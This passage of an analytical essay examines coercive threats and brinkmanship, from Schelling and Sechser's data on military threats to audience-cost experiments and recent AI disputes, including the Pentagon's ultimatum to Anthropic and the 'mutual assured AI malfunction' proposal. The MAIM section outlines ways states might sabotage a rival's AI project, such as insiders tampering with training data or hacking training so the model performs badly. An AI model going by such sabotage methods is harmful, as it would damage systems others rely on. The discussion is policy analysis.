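After the Soviet commander shot down the U-2, Kennedy still had to decide how to respond. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott think Schelling's account leaves out this decision. An accident starts a nuclear war only if somebody chooses to respond with nuclear weapons. In their version of the slope, a climber who slips lands on a ledge and must decide whether to jump further down or climb back up. A perfectly calm and rational climber would always climb back up, so accidents alone should not frighten the other side very much.

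They answer that the leader's own reactions are a source of chance. Nobody, perhaps not even the president, can be sure what a president will do when humiliated or exhausted. Psychologists have found that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear has the opposite effect. People at the top of organisations also tend to overestimate their control over events.

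Diplomats have sometimes tried to use this. During the 1973 Middle East war, the Soviet ambassador told the American Secretary of State that people in Moscow were so angry that they wanted to send troops. He was suggesting that Soviet policy no longer depended on a cool calculation of interests.

President Nixon tried to fake the same thing. He wanted North Vietnam to believe he was so obsessed with communism that he might use nuclear weapons, and he told his adviser Henry Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was "out of control". In 1969 he sent eighteen bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. It didn't work. A North Vietnamese official explained that Hanoi could see American troops gradually leaving Vietnam, and concluded that Nixon had less and less force to threaten it with. The operation also created a real risk of an accident, as two of the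 bombers flew so close together that a classified military report called it unsafe.

If a leader really were out of control, his enemies would have no reason to think that giving in would stop him.

Pauly and McDermott use such episodes as illustrations, which show that emotion can matter but not how often it decides a crisis. Some of the biases they describe also lead to opposite mistakes. They cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's finding that leaders tend to see an adversary as more united than it is. During the Cuban missile crisis, however, Kennedy's advisers saw the Soviet leadership as more divided than it was. When Khrushchev followed a conciliatory letter with a tougher one, they concluded that hard-liners were pressuring him or had taken over, but the Soviet leadership had discussed and approved both letters.

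But anger could change whether a threat is worthwhile. Schelling's burglars become more likely to stop as the risk rises, whereas a government may become less likely to yield because it resents being pushed. If the pressure from A's threat raises *s* from 0.4 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the threat is no longer worth making.

### Did leaders ever lose control?

*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a published debate, returns to a more basic objection that the historian Marc Trachtenberg made around 1990. He argued that the belief in inadvertent war, a great war that nobody decides to start, rests to an extraordinary degree on one story about July 1914. In that story, military plans and mobilisation timetables swept Europe's statesmen into a war they had not chosen.

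Trachtenberg found very little evidence that leaders lost control of events in 1914. In his view, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to keep the peace after weeks of exhausting negotiation and let events take their course. Trachtenberg called this "an abdication of control". He also thought the usual story, which blames impersonal forces, was dangerous because it gives leaders an excuse. Leaders who expect historians to hold them responsible have a reason to be careful. Other scholars dispute his account of 1914.

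More recent sceptics doubt that brinkmanship happens much at all. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser have called it a "myth", and some studies conclude that leaders in a crisis mostly try to keep control. Joshua Rovner, a participant in the 2023 debate, suggests that brinkmanship may neither win concessions nor cause escalation. Another participant, Marika Landau-Wells, points out that if a risk of mechanical failure exists with or without a threat, it gives nobody a reason to comply.

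Trachtenberg's argument weakens the idea that a crisis can turn into a war by itself, but it weakens the threat that leaves something to chance much less. That threat works as long as B can't rule out that A will eventually make a disastrous choice. If Trachtenberg is right about Bethmann, a leader under enough strain may stop trying to prevent a war he could still have prevented. An opponent who wanted to avoid that war would have been right to worry about this possibility.

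The events of 1962 also don't depend on how anyone interprets 1914. As Trachtenberg would expect, someone had a choice, but it belonged to three officers aboard the submerged submarine, not to Kennedy or Khrushchev. Leaders can lose control over who decides, even if someone always makes the decision.

Governments may also have a safer alternative to brinkmanship. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and hinted at using nuclear weapons, the United States warned that it would answer a tactical nuclear strike with a severe conventional attack, rather than giving in or making nuclear threats of its own. Janice Gross Stein, in the same debate, presents this as a way to influence Russia's decision and to limit escalation if Russia did launch a nuclear strike. A smaller threat like this is easier to believe because a government might deliberately carry it out, although doing so would still risk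 a larger war.

If wars come from choices, governments can also reduce the danger by changing who makes the choices and how quickly. Hymans and colleagues report that Pauly and McDermott recommend that no leader have sole authority to use nuclear weapons, that nobody launch them on a warning alone, and that rivals keep hotlines open. The submarine's rule that three officers must agree was one such safeguard. But safeguards that lower the risk of disaster also weaken a threat that depends on that risk. In the example with stakes of 10 and 200, a precaution that cut *p* from 6% to 4% would reduce the chance of disaster by a third, but it would also remove B's reason to yield.

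## Do public threats get results, and what does backing down cost?

A leader who doesn't want to gamble with a shared disaster can stake his own reputation or money instead. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called these two methods tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by ensuring that he would be penalised for backing down later, usually by making a public threat. Political scientists call the penalty he would face at home an audience cost. A leader sinks costs by spending money he can't get back whatever happens next, for instance on mobilising troops. The hypothetical company Larkfield tied its hands when it publicly promised outside testing, and it would sink costs if it built the testers a laboratory.

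In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Suppose a government wants to keep a rival out of a disputed province. The province is worth 20 to some governments and only 4 to others, and the rival can't tell which kind it faces. In a war, the government has an even chance of keeping the province and loses 5 from the fighting. War is worth 5 to a government that cares a lot (half of 20, minus 5) and −3 to one that cares little. Nine rivals in ten stay out if they expect a fight, and the tenth invades anyway.

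If governments can only sink costs, one that cares little about the province might mobilise as a bluff and give the province up if the rival invaded. The bluff would be worth 3.6 on average (0.9 × 4), so mobilising shows that a government cares a lot only if it costs at least 3.6. A government that cares a lot bears this cost and ends up with 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 − 3.6 = 14.9 on average. A government that cares little doesn't mobilise, loses the province and gets nothing.

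Suppose each government can instead make a public threat, and would lose 10 if it backed down. It loses nothing by threatening if the rival stays out, so a government that cares a lot gets 18.5. A government that cares little makes the same threat. It would carry out the threat if the rival invaded, because it would lose 3 by fighting and 10 by retreating. On average it gets 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.3. Both kinds of government gain, but both now fight the one rival in ten who can't be deterred. If the two kinds are equally common, the chance of war doubles from 5% to 10%.

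Real signals often combine an upfront expense with a change in the government's incentives. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a government pays for mobilisation whether or not it fights, but mobilising also makes it more likely to win a war, and so makes fighting more attractive. Some leaders bluff in Slantchev's model, unlike in Fearon's.

### How often military threats work

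*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. Sechser left out threats made during a war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and demands too vague for the target to be sure what they meant. He kept threats that may have been insincere, such as bluffs and demands made in the hope of a refusal, because a target can't always tell the difference at the time.

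Sechser counted a threat as a success only if the target voluntarily did most of what the threatener demanded. The American threat against Iraq in 1990 therefore counts as a failure, even though the United States and its allies later drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats (41%) succeeded. Sechser cites two studies that found success rates of 59% and 50% for threats meant to stop an attack on a third country. But it is hard to know how many of those attacks anyone had really planned.

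| | Success rate if yes | Success rate if no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the threatener spend more on its military than the target? | 36% (59 of 163) | 60% (28 of 47) |
| Did only the threatener have nuclear weapons? | 18% (6 of 33) | 46% (81 of 177) |
| Was the threatener a democracy? | 40% (26 of 65) | 42% (61 of 145) |
| Did the threatener mobilise or make a show of force? | 50% (81 of 162) | 13% (6 of 48) |

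Surprisingly, stronger states did worse. Sechser's explanation is that targets have more reason to worry about their reputations when the threatener is strong. A country that gives in to a powerful neighbour shows that it will yield to threats, and the neighbour will still be able to threaten it next year. For the same reason, a small supplier might refuse a giant customer's first demand for a discount.

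Another explanation is that the data leave out threats that work without being spoken. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes, and in 80 of them the other side gives way before hearing any demand. If the state makes threats in the remaining 20 and succeeds in 7, it gets its way in 87 disputes, but the success rate of its spoken threats is only 35%. A weak state with 100 disputes might make threats only in the 20 where it likes its chances, and succeed in 12. Its success rate would be 60%, even though it got its way in far fewer disputes.

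Sechser thinks unspoken threats are a smaller problem for his dataset than for studies of deterrence, because it is hard to hint at a specific demand. That seems right for a demand to hand over a particular town, but it is less convincing when a government quietly drops a policy because it can guess what its neighbour would say. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of compellence attempts by nuclear states at 30%. They expect a large nuclear advantage to help mainly where the two sides had not already taken it into account when the crisis began. So the table doesn't show that becoming weaker would make a state's threats more effective.

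A show of force has the largest effect in the table. This partly reflects how much leaders care, since they are more likely to move troops when the issue matters to them, and the target may know that it matters even without a mobilisation. Still, a target that gave in immediately would have left the threatener no reason to mobilise, which should have raised the success rate for threats made with words alone, yet only six of those succeeded.

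Fearon's 1994 theory of audience costs holds that democratic leaders should do better in crises because voters can punish them for backing down, which makes their threats easier to believe. Sechser found no such advantage, and he doubts that tying hands works better than sinking costs. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation, draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to list American presidents' threats and mobilisations since 1970. Its abstract reports that the results call the theories of both tying hands and sinking costs into question.

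### Leaders rarely tie their hands

Democracies may show no advantage because their leaders seldom make the kind of threat the theory describes. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945 and found that leaders nearly always kept some room to retreat. They cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that committed a leader to something he wasn't already committed to. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". Fearon accepted that leaders often make vague threats and later back down, which doesn't happen in his model.

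In September 1962, President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union that "the gravest issues would arise" if it put offensive missiles in Cuba. Six weeks later, when he knew the missiles were there, he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care. His Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, said the government had promised to act but had never said how, and suggested that surveillance and a blockade might therefore be enough.

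The Suez crisis of 1956 is a rare case of leaders making a clear threat and then failing to carry it through. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France gave it twelve hours to pull its forces back and let theirs occupy positions along the canal. When Egypt refused, the two countries bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then withdrew under American financial pressure.

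Voters do not appear to have punished the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, for this inconsistency. In a poll just after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with the way he had handled the situation. He resigned two months later because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The French prime minister became more popular. Most British critics thought Eden should never have made the threat. In September, 49% had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34% had supported it, so many voters were relieved when he stopped.

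Democracy did not make the threat more convincing either. A public threat lets the other side see whether the speaker's own people support it. An adviser to the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that films of a huge anti-war rally in London led Nasser to cancel plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war.

President Carter did lose public support over Iran. Students had seized American diplomats in Tehran in November 1979, and the following April he threatened military action if new sanctions failed. A rescue mission a week later failed, and his ratings fell. But 58% of Americans had already wanted stronger action in January, before he made that threat. Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished him for being weak and incompetent, and would have done so even if he had made no threat. They admit that no pollster asked whether people minded the gap between his words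 and his actions.

Snyder and Borghard's cases show that voters care much more about the policy than about consistency, but they are weaker evidence that audience costs don't matter. The two found no case in which a public that had opposed using force then punished a leader for failing to use it. However, leaders who expected such punishment would avoid making clear threats. The shortage of clear threats could mean that leaders feared large audience costs, or simply that they wanted to keep their options open.

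### What voters tell pollsters

Experiments can avoid this problem because the researcher decides who makes a threat. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz published a study in which people judged hypothetical leaders in a foreign crisis. He varied what the leader had said and done so that he could directly measure the penalty for an empty threat. Snyder and Borghard report that the penalty was high even after Tomz allowed for respondents' own views on the use of force. People who disapproved cited the leader's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence.

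Other researchers have repeatedly found the same thing, and Evers, Fisher and Schaaf describe it in *Is There a Trump Effect?* as a consistent result among supporters of both parties. They wanted to know whether it also held for President Trump, who had boasted that he could shoot somebody without losing voters.

Presidents lose much less support for backing down when they give a good reason. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) used a similar scenario but had some presidents explain that new information had made backing down the sensible choice. In an early draft, they wrote that audience costs then "shrink dramatically". Real presidents sometimes get such information, as when the Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union wasn't sending fighter aircraft there. Politicians who change position on other issues can also recover lost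 support by giving persuasive reasons, according to research cited by Gooch (2022).

*Backing Out Or Backing In?* (2015) extended the test to leaders who break a promise to stay out of a conflict. Some respondents judged a president who threatened to use force and then didn't, while others judged one who promised to stay out and then joined the conflict. Both presidents lost support, and the one who dropped a threat lost more. But new information was a better excuse for dropping a threat than for breaking a promise to stay out.

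A company that pledges not to release a dangerous model and then releases it is more like the second president. If the result carries over, the company would face a smaller initial penalty but benefit less from saying that circumstances had changed. It is far from certain that the result does carry over, because respondents may simply be more willing to forgive a change of mind when it avoids a war than when it starts one.

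These experiments show that people disapprove of empty threats when a researcher points one out. Snyder and Borghard object that real news coverage may not make the contradiction so obvious. A leader would also have time to obscure it, for example by saying that the other side's actions weren't quite the ones he had warned about. We also can't infer from disapproval in a survey how many people would change their vote, or whether a foreign government would expect them to.

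The experiments also have to use the right comparison. Once a president's threat has failed, it's too late to keep quiet, so he has to choose between backing down and fighting, and voters may dislike both. Tomz didn't measure the political cost of going to war, so Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* used two large experiments to record presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

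### Should you say it in public?

Suppose a minister wants a concession worth 10 from a company. If she asks privately, she has a 20% chance of getting it, so the request is worth 2. Threatening the company in public raises the chance to 40%, but if the threat fails she has to back down and lose face, a loss of *m*. The threat is therefore worth 4 − 0.6*m*, which is more than 2 only if *m* is below about 3.3. She should ask privately if the loss of face would be greater than a third of the concession's value. The 40% is probably not too pessimistic, given Sechser's 41% success rate for threats by states.

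She could reduce *m* by leaving herself an excuse, as Kennedy did. But if the company sees from her statement that she could easily explain a retreat, it has less reason to give in, and her 40% may fall back towards 20%.

The evidence gives her some reason to put visible preparations ahead of strong language. She could hire the inspectors or draft the regulation before she says anything. She should also find out what her own supporters think, because they are likely to judge her on the policy, and the company will be watching them. If they already want a tough line, the company will find her threat easier to believe, but they might object to a softer policy even if she had never made a threat. If they don't, she can probably back down without losing much support, and the company may guess that.

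It is unclear how much of this applies to companies' threats and pledges. Sechser's dataset covers only states, the experiments concern presidents and wars, and companies have no national honour to defend. But an engineer who thinks Larkfield has broken its word can resign the same afternoon, and a customer can cancel a contract, whereas voters have to wait for an election and then judge a leader on everything at once. In 1980, only 8% of American voters said that the hostages were the main influence on their choice. Engineers and customers are also more likely than voters to have read the exact wording, so vague language may protect a company less than it protects a president.

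The finding that people punish the decision more than the contradiction probably does carry over. If Larkfield's safety researchers joined because they wanted outside testing, they will be angry if the company drops it, whether or not the chief executive promised it in public. Staff who never cared about the testing may be glad if it ends. A public pledge would then add less to the backlash against a retreat than Larkfield's rivals might suppose.

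The closest evidence on business comes from a laboratory game in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011), in which players defending a market could send free, non-binding threats to potential competitors. In the early rounds these threats kept competitors out, although in theory competitors should have ignored them. Defenders also became more willing to fight after making a threat, so someone who threatens a rival just to see what happens may find it harder to back down than she expected.

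## What have threats over AI looked like so far?

Most threats over AI leave little evidence apart from press reports. A dispute in early 2026 between the US defence department and Anthropic left much more, because the company sued and the two sides' emails became court evidence.

### The Friday deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and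 had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the department planned to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, politely traded draft clauses by email.

Meanwhile, both sides were making it harder for themselves to give way. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's new AI contracts allow any lawful use. An exception for Anthropic would break his own rule, and other suppliers could ask for the same. Amodei published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave the New York Times an interview about them in February. The two men had made incompatible commitments before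 anyone issued a threat, like a union and an employer who have each promised their own side a different wage.

They met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

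The first of these was a threat in Schelling's sense, since carrying it out would deprive the department of a tool that Hegseth had just praised. He made it more believable by saying that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. But the second threat undercut the first. Lin pointed out that using the Act would mean Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it. The two ideas are more compatible than she allowed, because the more an army depends on a tool, the more it has to fear from a supplier who can refuse to provide it. Still, talking about compelling delivery showed Anthropic how badly the department wanted its product.

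Amodei publicly refused on Thursday, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The company held to these limits the same week it loosened its own safety policy. At 3:47 on Friday afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the defence department and some other agencies six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military from having commercial dealings with Anthropic. He said that the department's position "will never waver" and that his decision was final. He did not invoke the Defense Production Act.

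Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In an article dated 4 March, The Information published what it said was a memo from Amodei to his staff, which dismissed the safeguards in a new Pentagon deal with the rival developer OpenAI as "safety theater". The emails in evidence end there, and no agreement followed.

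### Why neither side gave way

The department's main argument was about who makes decisions in war. The America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that these decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or restrict an important technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Michael recalled a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation might well take the offer to mean calling a company for permission.

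Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where one mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it appeared to. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

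That offer narrows the disagreement a good deal. The lawsuits were about whether the department could punish Anthropic for its refusal, not whether it could stop buying Claude, which nobody disputed.

### What the courts decided

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having a court manage how the department obtained AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld that designation two to one.

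The law in the California case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate one, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a future restriction would block something the department believed the contract allowed.

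Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent she wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

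| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| What did the ruling do? | Blocked the designation under the first law, the order to federal agencies and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Let the department keep Anthropic out of its own contracts |

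The difference in wording explains how both rulings can stand, but not why judges looking at much the same facts disagreed about motive (the middle row). Their disagreement matters to anyone facing a similar ultimatum. If the D.C. Circuit is right, Anthropic could have avoided the designation only by giving in. If Lin is right, a quiet refusal would probably have harmed it far less than a public one.

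For now, the department can exclude Claude from its own work, but its contractors can still use Claude for other customers and other federal agencies can still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners against every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. He based this on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored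 the executive.

### What the ultimatum achieved

The department did not get what it demanded. By Sechser's standard for military threats, which counts only voluntary compliance, the ultimatum failed.

One possible reason is that Anthropic had no believable promise that complying would keep it safe. Trump issued his order before the deadline passed. The government's lawyers told Lin that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, and she concluded that signing on 27 February would not have saved the company. But the lawyers made that argument months afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done if Amodei had signed.

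The government had also threatened more than it was prepared to defend. Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic. In court, the Justice Department said that contractors could use Claude for other work and even, under a general licence, to write software for the Department of War's security systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then, the announcement had led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

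Anthropic survived comfortably. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This doesn't show that the threat was empty. Earlier in the year, when the government's lawyers pointed to the company's rising value, Lin replied that her injunction had been protecting it.

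The government also did not consistently treat Anthropic as a danger. The military used its models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and other agencies worked with the company on Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws. Michael nevertheless told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two limits described in the California judgment.

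Hegseth may have cared more about other suppliers. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared the same treatment. If those firms now accept terms they once would have resisted, the department benefited from punishing Anthropic even though Anthropic never gave in. But Hegseth had said before the deadline that other suppliers weren't raising these concerns, so it is hard to know whether the example changed anyone's behaviour.

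### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Governments could make much more dangerous threats against each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a state seemed close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would fear that the state might use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to begin.

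The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they want governments to make it more stable.

The escalation they describe starts with espionage. Once a state knows what its rival is building, it can sabotage the project covertly, for instance by having an insider tamper with the training data, or by hacking the training process so that the model performs badly. If that fails, it can openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling systems or power supply. The next step is physical attacks on the data centres, which they consider probably unnecessary, and the last is threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

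This threat is in one respect easier to believe than a nuclear one, because a government that expected a rival to dominate it would want to sabotage the rival's AI project anyway. By Schelling's definition, it would be giving a warning rather than making a threat. The government would still have to find the project in time, know when to act, and avoid starting a war.

Suppose a state values AI dominance at 100 and has to spend 10 to try for it. If sabotage only stops the project and does no further harm, it must succeed more than 90% of the time to deter the attempt. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of detecting the project in time and, if it does, an 80% chance of stopping it. The project would fail 64% of the time, and trying would still have an expected value of 0.36 × 100 − 10 = 26. To deter the attempt, the rival would have to impose an additional loss of more than 32.5 whenever it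 detected the project, which means escalating further. Sabotage too weak to deter may still be useful because it would stop nearly two in three projects, but the two states would then regularly be attacking each other's infrastructure.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could detect such projects reliably. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can produce a sudden advance without a larger data centre. A state that relied on such signs might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. The proposal's defenders answer that large AI projects are hard to keep secret, since they involve many people and a lot of equipment, and AI companies are not well protected against spies. That is a good reason to expect a rival to know that a project exists, but a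 weaker reason to expect it to know how close the project is to success.

*Superintelligence Strategy* emphasizes one threshold in particular, the point at which AI systems could carry out AI research by themselves and so improve very quickly. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer limits than the proposal supplies, and that states should set them early enough to leave time to respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity about where the line is, and that governments can clarify it by talking to each other. An earlier line would give states more time to respond, but they would have to threaten an attack over research that looks much less alarming and is worth a lot commercially.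 If a government announced such a line and then ignored a breach, its next warning would be harder to believe.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organisation, question the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction discourages both sides from attacking first, whereas MAIM relies on a willingness to do so. The target might retaliate, and neither side could be sure where the fighting would end. The target would also have good reason to spread its computing across many sites or protect it better. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly anticipates the last objection, pointing out that burying a huge data centre would take years and be very expensive, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep retaliation from getting out of control, it proposes that governments agree on the steps of escalation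 in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Hendrycks and Khoja's broader defence is that the alternatives are worse, because a state that fears losing the race won't simply wait. They may be right that governments will be tempted to use sabotage, but that is far from showing that the temptation would produce a stable peace. Inspections would help with detection and thresholds, but rivals who could agree to inspect each other's data centres would already have solved much of the problem MAIM is meant to solve.

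### Rare earths, tariffs and chips

The United States and China came closer to carrying out large threats in October 2025. On 29 September, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. China's commerce ministry responded on 9 October with new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. From 1 December, foreign manufacturers would need Chinese permission to export many products containing even small amounts of these metals, and China would examine requests involving advanced chips case by case.

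The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on "any and all critical software". American share prices fell sharply. That Sunday he told people not to worry about China.

Both leaders had spoken publicly and would have looked weak if they had retreated alone. But each measure was due to start some weeks later, so the leaders could withdraw together before the worst measures took effect. They met in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October controls and the United States suspended its September rule, each for a year, according to the White House (2025) in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations with China*. Trump dropped the 100% tariff and halved an existing 20% tariff over fentanyl. China promised to buy more American soybeans and to act against fentanyl ingredients, but kept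 the rare earth licensing system it had introduced in April.

China's threat appears to have worked, because the US suspended the rule that had provoked it. Trump's threat may also have worked, because China shelved its new controls. Much of what each side gained was relief from something the other had done in the previous five weeks, and each had shown the other where it was vulnerable.

### Did the threats pay?

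The Pentagon got no concession from Anthropic, while the two governments got concessions from each other. Nobody can score MAIM as a success or failure because it describes threats that might be made. These cases are far too few to estimate how often threats over AI work. If they succeeded 41% of the time, as the military threats in Sechser's collection did, two chosen at random would still both fail about a third of the time.

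As with military threats, these cases leave out pressure that worked without a confrontation. If a supplier read Hegseth's January order and quietly accepted the new clause, there would have been no ultimatum or lawsuit.

The two completed disputes suggest that a threat may be easier to back down from when both sides have something to concede. Washington and Beijing each had a measure to suspend, so each leader could present his retreat as part of an exchange. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to make a one-sided concession, then called his decision final while his under secretary was still negotiating. These differences may explain why the trade dispute ended more softly, but another possible reason is that China could hurt the United States far more than Anthropic could hurt the Pentagon.

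## When does a commitment invite others to exploit it?

An actor that has bound itself may have little left to trade, unlike Washington and Beijing in 2025. Others also know what it will do and can plan around it. A competitor can overtake a company that has promised to wait, an opponent can advance in steps too small to break a declared rule, and an ally who is sure of help can take risks he would otherwise avoid.

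### Small steps below the line

Schelling thought a child must have invented what he called "salami tactics". In *The Art of Commitment*, parents tell a child not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, since this gets no more of him wet, and then starts to wade. Soon his parents are begging him to stay where they can see him.

The tactic works because a defender loses something by enforcing a rule, so some breaches are too small to be worth a fight. Suppose the defender loses 10 by responding, and an opponent takes something worth 9 at a time. Each time, the defender does better by letting it go, but after five steps he has lost 45. The opponent can also call each step an accident, which lets him withdraw without embarrassment if the defender objects. If the defender doesn't object, the step becomes a precedent.

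Schelling's remedy was to get a reputation for occasionally reacting when there was no need to. If the opponent gains 9 when a step goes unanswered and loses 50 when the defender responds, a one in six chance of a response makes the step a bad bet. The defender can ignore most breaches, but sometimes has to fight over one that isn't worth fighting over.

If a state threatened to sabotage any AI project able to do research by itself, its rival could avoid triggering the threat by having an engineer approve each experiment, then each week's experiments, then each month's. Nvidia did something similar after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits on computing power and connection speed. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of a restricted chip with a connection speed below the limit, and the government took a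 year to close the gap.

A company can also weaken its own pledge through a series of small steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that says which safeguards its models need, partly guards against this. It covers any updated model with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability, however small the update. But a footnote says that modified versions of a model that fell short of that level will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Several modest improvements might add up to a significant increase without any one of them providing that reason.

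### Guarantees that make partners bolder

In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland. Leaving under fire would have been very hard, so they would have had to fight if China attacked. Schelling thought the United States would probably have had to help them, so Chiang had in effect committed his ally as well as himself.

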